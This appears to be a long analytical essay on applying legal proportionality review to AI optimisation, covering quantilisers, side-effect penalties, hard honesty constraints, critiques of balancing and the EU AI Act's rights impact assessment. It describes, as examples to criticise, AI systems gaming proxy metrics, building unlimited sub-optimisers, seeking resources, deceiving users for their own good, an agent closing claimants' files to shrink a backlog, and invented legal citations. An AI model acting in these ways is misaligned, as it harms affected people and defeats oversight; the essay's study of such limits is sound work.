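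The attraction is a guarantee about harms that nobody has thought to measure. Let γ(a) be the baseline probability of action a, P(a) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it, and c(a) its unknown cost, which is never negative. Selecting from the top fraction q cannot make any action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

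expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the baseline.

A 0.1-quantiliser does at most ten times as much expected harm as the baseline, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times as much. Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans that staff at a benefits agency might adopt would cause a disaster costing £1 million, and that the rest would cause no harm. Choosing plans as the staff do would cost £100 on average. A 0.1-quantiliser would cost at most £1,000 on average. A maximiser could cost the full £1 million, because the disastrous plan may be the one with the highest score.

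The guarantee also limits how often the system gives the rare, bizarre answer that a KL penalty fails to prevent. A 0.01-quantiliser could raise that answer's frequency from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can choose an answer only if it appears among the n samples, so the answer becomes at most n times as likely as before.

The quantiliser's bound lets us apply the marginal test even when nobody can list the harms. This combination is an inference, not part of Taylor's proposal. We assume that the scores of baseline actions are normally distributed. The table measures scores in standard deviations above the baseline average, and harm as a multiple of the baseline's expected harm.

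| q | Average score | Highest possible expected cost | Added cost limit per unit of added score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 | 1,282 |

Each tenfold increase in selectivity adds less to the score than the one before, and ten times as much to the possible harm. If a reviewer accepted up to 50 units of possible harm for one unit of score, the operator could use q = 0.1 but not q = 0.01. The table gives worst cases, so an operator with good evidence that the actual harm is lower could justify a smaller q.

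A quantiliser's safety depends on its baseline. If caseworkers wrongly stop payments in one case in 1,000, a 0.01-quantiliser that imitates them could do so in one case in ten without breaking its guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilisers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value, because even the baseline is then harmful.

MIRI lists repeated decisions as another weakness. A 0.1-quantiliser can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely as the baseline would, and a particular series of ten actions ten billion times as likely. The original bound still holds if the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each decision, so this matters mainly when the damage comes from a combination of decisions. For example, a thousand ordinary sales by a trading system could together crash a market, and a thousand ordinary decisions by a benefits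 system could together leave one neighbourhood without support.

The online reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One difficulty is choosing q. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, argues that an operator who does not know the cost function, or how much cost is too much, cannot derive q from the cost bound. Gillen would base q on the proxy's reliability, which the developer can estimate by testing the proxy on data it was not trained on. The system would then optimise hard in familiar situations and only weakly in unfamiliar ones.

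The estimate of reliability can be much too cautious. Gillen mentions a theoretical guarantee that a model for reading handwritten digits would err at most about 16% of the time, when its true error rate was about 1.8%. An operator relying on that guarantee would give up a lot of useful optimisation. Such a guarantee also provides little information about situations that the data does not cover at all. A commenter on the post adds that nearly every way of limiting optimisation is the best response to some worst case, so a reviewer could ask the operator which worst case the chosen limit guards against.

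### Penalties on side effects

Another approach is to subtract an action's side effects from its score. The benefits agency could maximise overpayments found minus one twelfth of the number of needless investigations. Its four settings would then score 350, 667, 67 and −6,167, and the system would choose 5,000 investigations. With the right weight, such a penalty gives the same limit as the marginal test, and the operator does not have to stop the system by hand.

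The measure of side effects is also a proxy, and the system will optimise against it. If the agency counts an investigation as needless only when staff close it without finding anything, a system that controls the timetable could keep unsuccessful cases open indefinitely. The recorded number of needless investigations would fall while more people lived under suspicion.

*Mild optimization*, a reference page on alignment ideas, illustrates this problem with a powerful AI system asked to paint one car pink. If the system tried to reduce its side effects as close to zero as possible, it might go to strange lengths. *Mild optimization* recommends giving the system a small task, penalising side effects, and limiting the effort it puts into both the task and reducing side effects, so that it paints the car, keeps the disturbance fairly low and stops.

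A system told to stop at "good enough" may still optimise too hard. Suppose an AI system that looks for benefit overpayments gets full marks for finding at least 1,000 and no extra credit for finding more. If the number it will find is uncertain, it can still raise its chance of reaching 1,000 from 99.9% to 99.99% by investigating more people. The agency using it could instead accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. That rule would allow a moderate plan, but it would also allow the system to investigate everyone or hand the task to a second system that maximises without limit.

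A quantiliser is less likely to build a powerful optimiser, because people in the baseline would rarely do that when asked for a painted car. But Gillen accepts that it might still build a maximiser, and suggests penalising plans that give the system much more power than expected. For a legal review, the simpler lesson is that a limit on one system should also cover any other system it builds or calls on. An agency should not be able to satisfy a cap on its own model by buying a list of suspects from a company whose search had no cap.

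### Doing no more than the task needs

Arbital's *Minimality principle* applies a similar idea to the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability or better. The principle assumes that, in such dangerous conditions, a slightly more powerful system is slightly more dangerous. The first AGI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop later AGIs from destroying the world.

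The principle covers the system's reasoning as well as its actions. A plan with few visible effects may still require a dangerous kind of search, such as one that considers strategies from every field. Arbital suggests that the system should search within one field for most routine work. Wider searches should be rarer and visible to the programmers, who would have to give permission and check the results before the system went ahead.

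This resembles the necessity stage and the similar rule in UNESCO's Recommendation, but it gives developers a clearer idea of what to restrict. For example, a benefits system could be allowed to compare figures on a claim form but need separate approval to search for other ways of reducing the agency's spending, which might include discouraging people from applying.

The principle has no balancing stage. It assumes that the aim is worth the remaining danger, which is plausible if the aim is to prevent the destruction of the world, but not if it is to find benefit errors, where even the least dangerous effective plan might do too much harm. The principle also sets a minimum level of power as well as a maximum, because the system must be able to achieve the aim. An AGI too weak to prevent the disaster would fail the task, however restrained it was.

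A broader reason for restraint is that an open-ended goal gives a system a lasting reason to acquire resources at other people's expense. Extra money and computing power are always useful to a system meant to make as much profit as possible, whereas they soon stop being useful to one meant to find the errors in this year's claims. Developers have reason to avoid open-ended goals even when they approve of them, since a very capable system could impose one group's values on everyone for a long time. In practice, limited and open-ended goals can be hard to tell apart. "Write the most profitable plan you can" and "carry out this plan" both look like limited tasks, but together they amount to maximising profit.

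The main objection to all these limits is that weaker optimisers lose out to stronger ones. Gillen concedes that randomising a system's choices makes it less useful, and that a strict limit would tempt people to bypass it. A company that stops at the proportionate level may lose business to one that optimises further.

The objection is weakest past the peak, where a company that optimises harder does worse at the real task. But that company may still win customers or investors if they judge it by the proxy. A chatbot that flatters its users could get better ratings than one that gives better advice. Before the peak, the company that optimises harder has a real advantage, and the reviewer has to decide whether to count it as a gain. If a lender reads applicants' private messages and takes good borrowers from its rival, its profit rises, but the number of good borrowers who get loans may not.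 A reviewer whose aim is wider access to credit should give no weight to borrowers who only switch lenders.

A public benefits agency has no competitor, so it cannot argue that optimising less would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Lenders can, but a law that applies to every lender would remove most of the disadvantage. The argument is strongest for AI developers in different countries, because they have no common regulator. A developer that limits its own system reduces the danger from that system, but the total danger may rise if a less careful rival then takes the lead. To answer this argument, the careful developer would need an agreement that its rivals also keep to, or a way to stay safe from a stronger system while optimising less.

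## Does balancing have a right answer?

The imaginary benefits agency had to stop at 5,000 investigations because its reviewer thought finding one overpayment justified at most 12 needless investigations. A reviewer who accepted 30 would have let it investigate 20,000 people. Some critics of proportionality say that neither number can be correct. Others say that the reviewer should not be trading innocent people's privacy for money at all, or that the arithmetic hides a personal moral choice. These objections are separate, and some are stronger than others.

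### Comparing without a common scale

In a 1988 case about interstate trade, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Length and weight have no common unit, and neither do privacy and public safety. The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina argues that this creates a dilemma. If balancing means choosing the option with the most value overall, judges need a unit that does not exist. If it only means thinking hard about what is right, judges can do that, but the test does not help them do it.

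Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian legal scholar, agrees that there is no common unit but denies that a comparison needs one. Judges compare a particular loss with a particular gain, not privacy in general with safety in general. In 1997, for example, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld a duty to print health warnings on tobacco packets. The duty barely limited the manufacturers' freedom to do business, and smoking gravely damages health. Most people can see which matters more without measuring either. Alexy's ratings of light, moderate and serious rest on judgements like this one.

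Barak suggests that judges compare the social importance of gaining the extra benefit with that of preventing the extra harm. This supplies the single quantity that Scalia found missing, but no way to measure it, and two judges can still disagree about how important something is.

Both replies work best when one side clearly matters more. Suppose reasonable people disagree about how many honest claimants' bank statements the state may read to catch one fraudster, with answers ranging from r₁ = 10 to r₂ = 50. A measure with gain g and harm h is proportionate on every reasonable view if h ≤ r₁g, and disproportionate on every reasonable view if h > r₂g. A search that reads five honest people's statements for each fraudster passes, and one that reads 200 fails. If it reads 30, the answer depends on whom the agency asks. Incommensurability is therefore a serious problem only for the cases in between.

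Somebody still has to decide those cases. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* uses the example of abortion, where any law has to choose between the life of the embryo and the woman's control over her body. Citing the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, it also notes that courts balance in labour, tort and criminal law with much less controversy. Many critics accept that such choices are unavoidable but object to unelected judges overruling an elected legislature in constitutional cases.

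That objection is much weaker when a reviewer examines a company's AI system, because the reviewer would be deferring to a company that nobody elected either, rather than to a legislature, as a court would. It regains some force when a public agency optimises a target that a legislature has set in law.

### Rights as trumps

Other critics would object to balancing even if judges could weigh rights perfectly. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that rights should act as a firewall against arguments about what is good for society, and that they lose this function once judges treat them as values to be weighed. The legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis calls proportionality an assault on human rights. Grégoire Webber, another legal scholar, thinks it leaves every right open to negotiation, and wants legislatures to define what each right protects. Kyritsis (2014), in *Whatever Works*, traces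 much of this criticism to the idea that a right should trump competing considerations rather than be weighed against them.

Suppose a new model saves each of a million claimants one minute on a form, nearly 17,000 hours in total, but wrongly cuts off one disabled man's income for a year. A system that maximises hours saved, minus a fixed number of hours for each wrongful stoppage, will accept the exchange if that fixed number is smaller than the total hours saved. Many people would say that the man's claim doesn't depend on how many others save a minute.

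Defenders reply that the test does not require adding up minutes. As Kyritsis describes their position, proportionality is a neutral structure, and the weights have to come from a theory of rights. A reviewer who thinks tiny gains never add up to a serious one can apply the test on that basis. The judges in the Cardiff facial recognition case likewise refused to add up negligible harms.

Kai Möller, who also criticised Alexy's idea of optimising rights, distinguishes several kinds of balancing. The crudest counts every interest according to how much it matters to the person who has it. A better kind gives no weight to some interests and harms, such as a wish to stop other people living as they choose, or the harm of losing a fair competition. Another kind covers cases where neither side always wins, but comparing the interests doesn't settle which should win. His example is torture, which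 is wrong even if it would save some lives, but might be permissible if it would save a great many.

A developer who combines everyone's satisfaction into one score is using the crudest kind of balancing. If neighbours enjoy seeing benefit claimants investigated, their enjoyment raises the score unless the developer leaves it out. The defenders' reply helps a court more than a developer, because a judge can notice an improper interest when it comes up, while a developer has to exclude it before the system runs.

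Kyritsis takes a position between the two camps. Möller bases proportionality on a very broad right to autonomy, under which even a serial killer may demand a justification for the ban on murder. Kyritsis thinks that such a right would burden other people too much and that the test doesn't need it. He sees proportionality as a legal tool that courts should use if it protects rights better, given what judges can know and how institutions work. Whether it does is partly an empirical question. The same standard could apply to a review of AI systems, in which case reviewed systems should violate fewer rights than unreviewed ones.

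### Lawyers' politics and lawyers' verdicts

Tsakyrakis also complains that talk of weights makes a moral choice look like a technical one. Alexy replies that judges have to defend each rating in public, which makes the choice easier to criticise. Neither argument shows how much the test constrains the person applying it.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) describe their study, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, as the first experiment on this. In the summer of 2013, they had 331 Israeli lawyers, legal academics and master's students in law read about a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each participant read one of 16 randomly assigned versions, which combined four descriptions of the goal with four levels of danger to people's rights. Participants answered a yes-or-no question for each stage of the test, then rated the plan's overall proportionality from 1 to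 6.

| Change to the plan | Change in the probability of calling it proportionate |
|---|---|
| The goal is to prevent an attack, not to punish one | +20.0 points |
| The attack would be severe | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| The targets are senior | +7.6 points (not significant) |
| Arrest is not feasible | +13.6 points (borderline) |
| The car is outside the city, with fewer bystanders | +23.7 points |
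| The targets are on a motorcycle, so a passenger is less likely | +1.9 points (not significant) |

The facts mattered, mostly in the direction the test requires. However, the severity of the attack made no difference, which is surprising because balancing is supposed to take account of the size of the gain. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues suggest that the wording or the sample size may be responsible.

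Politics mattered at least as much. The probability of approving a plan was 90.9% for hawks, 78.1% for people in the political centre and 52.1% for doves. The gap of almost 39 points between hawks and doves is about as large as the combined effect of all three changes that made the plan less dangerous to people's rights. But changes in the facts shifted hawks' and doves' approval by similar amounts.

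Answering the questions at all four stages did not reduce the influence of politics on the lawyers. They were less likely to approve a plan when the researchers required a yes at every stage than when they counted only the balancing question, but the gap between hawks and doves was no smaller and may have been slightly larger.

The researchers assigned the facts at random but could not assign political views, so the gap may have other causes. For example, hawks may believe that targeted killings prevent more attacks, a factual question that the descriptions left open. No real person's life depended on the answers. Few subjects divide Israelis as much as this one, so reviewers might well disagree less about software that checks tax forms.

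van Aaken and Sarel (2022), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, offer more reassuring evidence. They gave administrative judges, law students and other students legal cases with different framings. The framing had very little effect on the judges' proportionality decisions, although other behavioural effects did influence them in tasks unrelated to proportionality. An operator may therefore gain little by describing a model to an experienced judge as "95% accurate" instead of "wrong one time in 20". But resistance to wording is not the same as resistance to one's own politics, which this experiment did not set out to measure.

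These results are a reason to use several reviewers with different views in an AI review, and to publish where they disagree. A single reviewer could follow every step honestly and still reach an answer that a colleague would reject. Panel members who start from different positions can at least find out whether they agree about which facts would change their minds.

### What judges do instead of weighing

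*Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment* (Petersen, 2014) finds that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court seldom used balancing to strike down laws in its first two and a half decades. The court began to rely on balancing for this purpose only in the late 1970s, once its position was stronger, and balancing has since become its main way of reviewing laws. If balancing let judges do as they liked, we might expect them to have used it to strike down laws from the start.

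Petersen's explanation is that a court can't enforce its own rulings. Politicians can ignore a judgment, cut the court's budget or change how judges are chosen, and they hold back mainly because the public respects the court as a neutral body. A weak court that strikes down a law with a method most scholars call arbitrary puts that respect at risk. On this account, a court needs power before it can use balancing, and doesn't get that power from balancing. The timing fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the judges needed 25 years to develop the method. Petersen's *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* extends the study to Canada and South Africa, and concludes that the test leaves judges a lot of discretion but that institutional pressures keep all three courts from abusing it.

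The stage at which laws fail also depends on the court. Unlike German judges, Canadian judges almost never strike down a measure at balancing alone. Much of the difference comes from the strict German reading of necessity, which leaves judges to consider many milder alternatives under balancing. For instance, one German law required people who trim horses' hooves to qualify as full farriers. The judges accepted that the extra training might bring some small benefit, but thought theoretical knowledge was enough because a trimmer could send difficult cases to a farrier.

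*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* examines every decision in the court's official reports that struck down a statute at the balancing stage. By Petersen's own classification, more than 85% follow one or more of four patterns, and the hoof-care ruling belongs to the pattern where a measure fits its purpose badly. In another pattern, the court accepts the aim but requires the state to pay for it. For example, Hesse could require publishers to give libraries a free copy of every book, but had to compensate a publisher of expensive art catalogues with small print runs.

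The court also looks for inconsistency. A law required officials to publish the names of people declared legally incapable because of alcoholism or reckless spending, supposedly to protect those who did business with them. These people were only a tenth of all those declared legally incapable, and the danger was just as great with the rest, so the judges concluded that the law's real purpose was to stigmatise. In the remaining pattern, the court keeps the law but exempts a small group that the law burdens especially heavily. Most of the other decisions concern criminal law, and even there the judges make only marginal corrections to a measure. Similarly, in the 2023 police data ruling, the court accepted the software but required stricter conditions for its use.

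A reviewer of an AI system could use these patterns to avoid much of the dispute about values. The reviewer could ask whether the agency compensates people whose payments it wrongly stops, whether it could drop a source of data that adds almost nothing, and whether it could give people in hospital more time to answer letters. If the stated aim is correct payments, the reviewer could also ask why the model looks for overpayments but not underpayments. The reviewer can ask all of these questions without deciding how much privacy is worth in money.

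The patterns won't cover every case, and a reviewer will sometimes have to say that a system does too much harm for what it achieves. According to Petersen, only a reviewer with a secure position will do that. An ethics board whose members the company can dismiss has a strong incentive to make only small corrections.

### Limits that no gain can buy off

If some values can't be traded, it may seem that a developer should treat them as hard constraints and keep them out of the objective function. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for this approach to honesty. They think AI systems should maximise competence, meaning how well the systems solve the user's actual problem, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

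Their best argument concerns lies that help people. A patient may be more likely to take a medicine if an AI system exaggerates how well it works. Suppose the developer scores each answer by its health benefit, minus a penalty λ of 10 for each lie. A lie that brings 20 units of benefit then scores higher than an honest answer that brings none. Raising λ to 30 stops that lie but permits one that brings 40. Training only on results doesn't distinguish a good honest answer from a useful deception, so the system would learn to deceive people for their own good. Under a constraint, the system chooses only among honest answers, however much a lie would help. It can still decide what to emphasise and when to raise a painful subject, as an honest doctor would. If no acceptable answer exists, it can refuse.

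Kazeev and Phan concede that the constraint isn't absolute in practice, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them whenever they asked for a sales pitch. They settle for a higher standard than the surrounding society's. The assistant may write a persuasive pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. Constraints can also conflict. European law sometimes requires search engines to leave out results about a person, which makes an answer incomplete. Kazeev and Phan would have a system comply as narrowly as the law permits and disclose the omission where it can. If a government orders a system to assert something false, no answer meets all the constraints, and the developer has to obey or leave the market.

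They also answer the charge that honesty and lawfulness are Western values presented as universal. They accept that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but say that each constraint can be checked against something other than popularity, such as whether the system's statements match its own estimates. They answer the objection that the public should choose an AI system's values by saying that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. These replies work better for accuracy than for honesty. Their definition of honesty rules out "strategically incomplete" answers but allows careful emphasis, and somebody has to decide when careful emphasis makes an answer strategically incomplete.

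Incommensurability doesn't by itself justify a hard constraint. A hard constraint on privacy would mean that privacy always takes priority over safety, which doesn't follow from the lack of a common scale for the two. The argument about helpful lies is better because its reason is specific to honesty. People can't rely on a system that deceives them whenever it expects a good result, and they can't check whether its expectations are right.

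A hard constraint also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Kazeev and Phan avoid part of this problem by defining honesty in terms of what the system estimates to be true, so an honest mistake does not break the rule. Other limits depend on uncertain facts. If an agency may never stop payments to someone entitled to them, and every case carries some small doubt, it can never stop any payments. It could accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, but it would then have to explain why that number is right. South Wales Police's limit on false alerts was also one in 1,000, and the force must have chosen it by some kind of weighing.

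Hard constraints therefore move much of the balancing to the rule-writing stage. This is still worth doing because people can discuss a rule in public before the system runs, and the optimiser can't redo the balancing whenever an exception would improve its score.

### Can an optimiser keep a limit?

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) argues that optimising systems can never be governed by norms. Unlike a rule such as "do not print this word", a norm such as "do not assert something without enough evidence" has to guide behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. Sarma thinks that responding to norms requires being able to treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and to stop when one of them is threatened.

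According to Sarma, training on human feedback rules out both. It compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one number, because the mathematics requires it. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 101, the system will give an inaccurate answer that pleases the user. A system that always picks the highest-scoring option also never really stops, because it treats a forbidden action as a low-scoring one and moves on to the next best. Sarma's example is a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked it whether the decisions were real, and it had said yes.

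Sarma adds a regress argument. A system checking whether its own reasoning has failed must use that same reasoning, and a second monitor would need a third to check it. The alarm therefore has to interrupt the process from outside, as pain makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove before thinking. Sarma thinks that refusal training fails because it only changes the scores, and that the use of a safety filter shows the optimiser needs outside control. Sarma also argues that even a strict ranking of objectives fails, because the system must at some point stop improving the first objective and turn to the second, which reveals how much of one it will give up for the other.

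The claim about rankings is too strong. Suppose a system prefers answer x to answer y if x is more accurate, and compares how pleasing they are only if they are equally accurate. Then no gain in pleasantness can make up for any loss of accuracy. If both qualities vary continuously, no single numerical score can represent this ordering. But the ordering is impractical, because two answers will almost never be exactly equal in accuracy, so pleasantness would hardly ever count. Designers would have to decide what is accurate enough, which requires the judgement they hoped to avoid.

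A larger difficulty is that Sarma's argument applies to systems in which maximisation determines every step. A language model normally picks its words using probabilities learned in training, without calculating a reward. Sarma exempts human beings on similar grounds, since evolution optimised our ancestors but does not make each of our decisions. If that exemption is sound, a trained network might qualify for it too. Sarma says that outside observers can prove that a system lacks the necessary alarm but never that it has it, and treats flattery and invented facts as signs that it is missing. People also flatter and make things up, so the same evidence would count against us. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could pass.

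A proportionality review doesn't depend on whether the AI system can respond to norms. A court reviewing facial recognition asks the police to justify using it, and a cap on the number of names on a watchlist binds the force whatever its software can do. Sarma's distinction between norms and rules matters more in practice, because designers can write constraints only for dangers they have thought of. A benefits model with a cap on home visits might still wear claimants down with repeated requests for documents. The operator therefore needs people who can recognise a new problem and stop the system.

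### Banning a whole kind of system

Wang and colleagues would presume predictive optimisation illegitimate until its developers justify it. Tafani, in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, would ban it outright for decisions that significantly affect people's lives, arguing that no design could make it acceptable. Tafani draws on Langdon Winner, a theorist of technology who held that some technologies bring a particular political order with them. Tafani says that a system that supposedly predicts people the way we predict that milk will go sour treats them as things, not as people who can decide what to do.

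Tafani also thinks that such systems break basic promises of the rule of law. The law should treat equivalent acts alike, but a model may treat two people differently because of facts unrelated to the case. People should be able to know in advance what will get them into trouble, which is impossible when a model can flag them for a correlation that nobody could have guessed. Everyone becomes a suspect, since the system has to watch everybody to pick anyone out. Tafani considers it inadequate to require only an impact assessment, because an assessment looks for harm, and a state can violate a right without causing any.

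Courts share several of these concerns. The CJEU requires pre-determined criteria for searching passenger data, and German judges treat the analysis of police records as an interference even if the person suffers no harm afterwards. But under proportionality, an interference is a violation only if the state cannot justify it, and Tafani's argument does not allow for such a justification.

The claim that these systems do not work is also too broad, since the flaws Wang and colleagues found do not show that every system fails to achieve its aim. Someone can predict what people will do without denying that they make choices. A lender who thinks 3% of similar borrowers will default can accept that each of them is free to pay. If it is wrong to judge someone by a group's record, it is also wrong when a loan officer does it from experience, so Tafani would need to explain why a ban should cover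 only the software.

The case for a ban is strongest where the state uses a prediction to take away someone's liberty. A man detained because people like him often reoffend can't prove that he would not have reoffended. The case is much weaker where a college uses a prediction to offer a student extra help that she can decline. A legislature could reasonably ban the first use and leave the second to ordinary review, but it would have to compare what is at stake in each to draw that line.

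### Handing the hard choices to people

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Suppose someone can't choose between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year for law should decide it, but usually it doesn't. Parity gives defenders of balancing another answer to Scalia, because a judge can compare two values carefully and still find that neither outweighs the other.

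*Aligning AI with Human Values*, a draft paper by Chang (2025), applies this to the design of AI. Chang thinks that current systems rest on mistaken assumptions about human values. One is that a designer can reach a goal such as fairness by pursuing the same proxy across many situations. Amazon's recruitment software, for example, favoured applicants who resembled past successful employees, most of whom were men, and marked down applications that mentioned women's clubs. Chang proposes that systems work directly with information about values, and that designers build separate, smaller systems for choices in which the same things matter. In hard choices, a person would decide, and the system would learn from the decision.

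This fits the range of reasonable exchange rates for reading bank statements. The agency could let its system carry out searches that read fewer than 10 honest people's statements per fraudster, block those that read more than 50, and refer the rest to a person. These numbers extend Chang's proposal, and Chang might reject them as another proxy for values. But a system could use them to separate easy cases from hard ones without assuming that every case has a single right answer.

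The system has to recognise a hard choice before it can hand that choice over. If its designers set the range of hard choices too narrowly, it will settle contested questions alone, and the people affected may never learn that there was a choice. Information about values is also difficult to get without proxies. People have to label examples as fair or unfair, and a system trained on those labels learns what the labellers called fair, which may differ from what is fair.

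The people who decide may not balance well either. Sarma warns that organisations respond to fast AI systems by giving staff quotas and less time for each case, until staff check only whether the output looks right. If a benefits system refers 300 hard cases a day to one caseworker, she has less than two minutes for each. Referring only the hardest cases reduces her workload, but leaves her with no easy cases.

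People will decide differently even when they have plenty of time. In the Israeli experiment, the answer depended heavily on the lawyer's politics, and such differences are likely to matter most in hard choices. If each caseworker settles these individually, two claimants in the same position may get opposite results. It would be fairer for the agency to put the choice to a panel once, as a question of policy, and publish the answer. Caseworkers could then follow the policy, and a claimant who thought it wrong would know what to challenge.

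## Who would apply the test?

Courts apply the proportionality test to only a few AI systems, usually years after the systems enter use. Police in Cardiff scanned shoppers' faces in December 2017, and the Court of Appeal ruled against them in 2020. But a developer can retrain a model every week, and an operator can change its objective with a single line of code. For the test to limit optimisation in time, somebody would have to apply it before a court does. That could be the organisation that uses the system, a regulator, or even the AI system itself.

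### What a court brings to the test

A proportionality case needs a person whose right is at stake, a party that has to justify the measure affecting that right, and an independent reviewer with the power to stop it. In the SyRI case, Dutch residents had a right to private life, the state had to defend its law, and independent judges declared the law not binding.

A private company often has no such duty to justify its objective, because constitutional rights mainly bind the state. A company may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and it has rights of its own, such as the freedom to do business. If a legislature restricts the company's AI system, the restriction has to pass the proportionality test, even though the system itself may never have to. A person refused a loan therefore has to find a specific law that the lender broke, and that law may cover only some of the test's four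 questions, as American disparate impact law does. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, companies should provide a justification, but compliance is voluntary.

An AI agent, which chooses its own steps in carrying out a task, may not have a fixed objective to review. Suppose a benefits agency tells an agent to reduce its backlog of claims. The agent chooses the number of open files as its measure of progress, and finds that it can lower this number fastest by closing the file of anyone who takes more than three days to answer a letter. A reviewer who had approved the agency's instruction would not have known about the three-day limit. A claimant could not sue the agent, because AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with duties of their own, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The agency would have to answer for the limit, and it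 might not know how the agent arrived at it.

A court also hears the people affected. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes a fair hearing as one in which each side can present its case, question the other side's witnesses and have a representative. The decision-maker relies only on material that both sides could answer, and gives reasons. Lawyers today mostly treat this as a matter of fairness, but the principle originally also reflected a belief that a judge who hears everyone is more likely to decide correctly. That second reason matters a great deal for optimising systems. A claimant who missed the three-day limit because she was in hospital, for example, can describe a harm that nobody at the agency had thought to measure.

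### The EU's impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not usually cover a private employer that uses a model to choose between job applicants.

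The current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

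The deployer then sends the results to a supervisory authority. None of the six items requires the deployer to assess whether the system works, whether something milder would work as well, or whether the gain justifies the harm. An agency could report that its model will wrongly stop about 200 people's payments each year and that a caseworker will handle their complaints. That report could be complete and honest without giving any reason to use the model.

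Some of the missing questions come up in a separate assessment under data protection law. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, which combines the two assessments, has a section on necessity and proportionality in its data protection part. Since July 2026, the AI Act has let deployers refer to the data protection assessment, or copy relevant parts of it, instead of answering the same question twice. But that assessment concerns the use of personal data, and a system that uses only necessary data could still optimise the wrong objective or pursue the right one too aggressively.

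The duty to assess fundamental rights under Article 27 doesn't apply until 2 December 2027, because the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) postponed it. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to assess it. Public bodies have other duties in the meantime. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Pavlidis and Kastanas, 2025) examines the Act alongside older principles of administrative law, including proportionality and the duty to give reasons.

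### Can operators assess themselves?

An agency that assesses its own model has a reason to find it acceptable. Where the AI Act requires an outside body to certify a system, that body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and its staff may not help to design or sell such systems. But Article 27 has no similar rule. It requires the deployer to notify the authority but not to wait for its approval.

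Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, may still read the assessment, because the amended Act lets them obtain the documents they need through the supervisory authority. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers under the Act. With some exceptions, it supervises AI systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model behind them, which would cover many AI agents. It can demand access and explanations, inspect offices, appoint independent experts and impose fines. A proportionality reviewer would need these powers, but the AI Office has them to enforce the Act, which doesn't generally require companies to answer the four questions.

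Lack of skill is another problem. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment, and found that many of those working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess it systematically. ENNHRI (April 2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called for assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. The Spanish consumer federation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), wants affected groups to take part in the discussion and deployers to document it well enough for others to review.

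These proposals would supply part of what a court provides, but they could also become a formality. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and DIHR, warns that deployers will be tempted to treat the assessment as a checklist. The AI Office must produce a questionnaire for deployers, and the Commission has asked for comments on a draft, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questionnaire's legal purpose is to simplify compliance, but it could still help if it asked deployers which alternatives they tried and why they rejected them, because an outside reviewer could check the answers.

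### Four levels and no average

In May 2026, the European Commission's research department published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, in which the legal scholar Mantelero (2026) sets out a method for rating harm to rights. It offers advice to researchers who apply for EU funding and to the ethics experts who review their projects, and "does not constitute official EU guidance".

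As Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are at risk and how hard the damage would be to repair. The assessor does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

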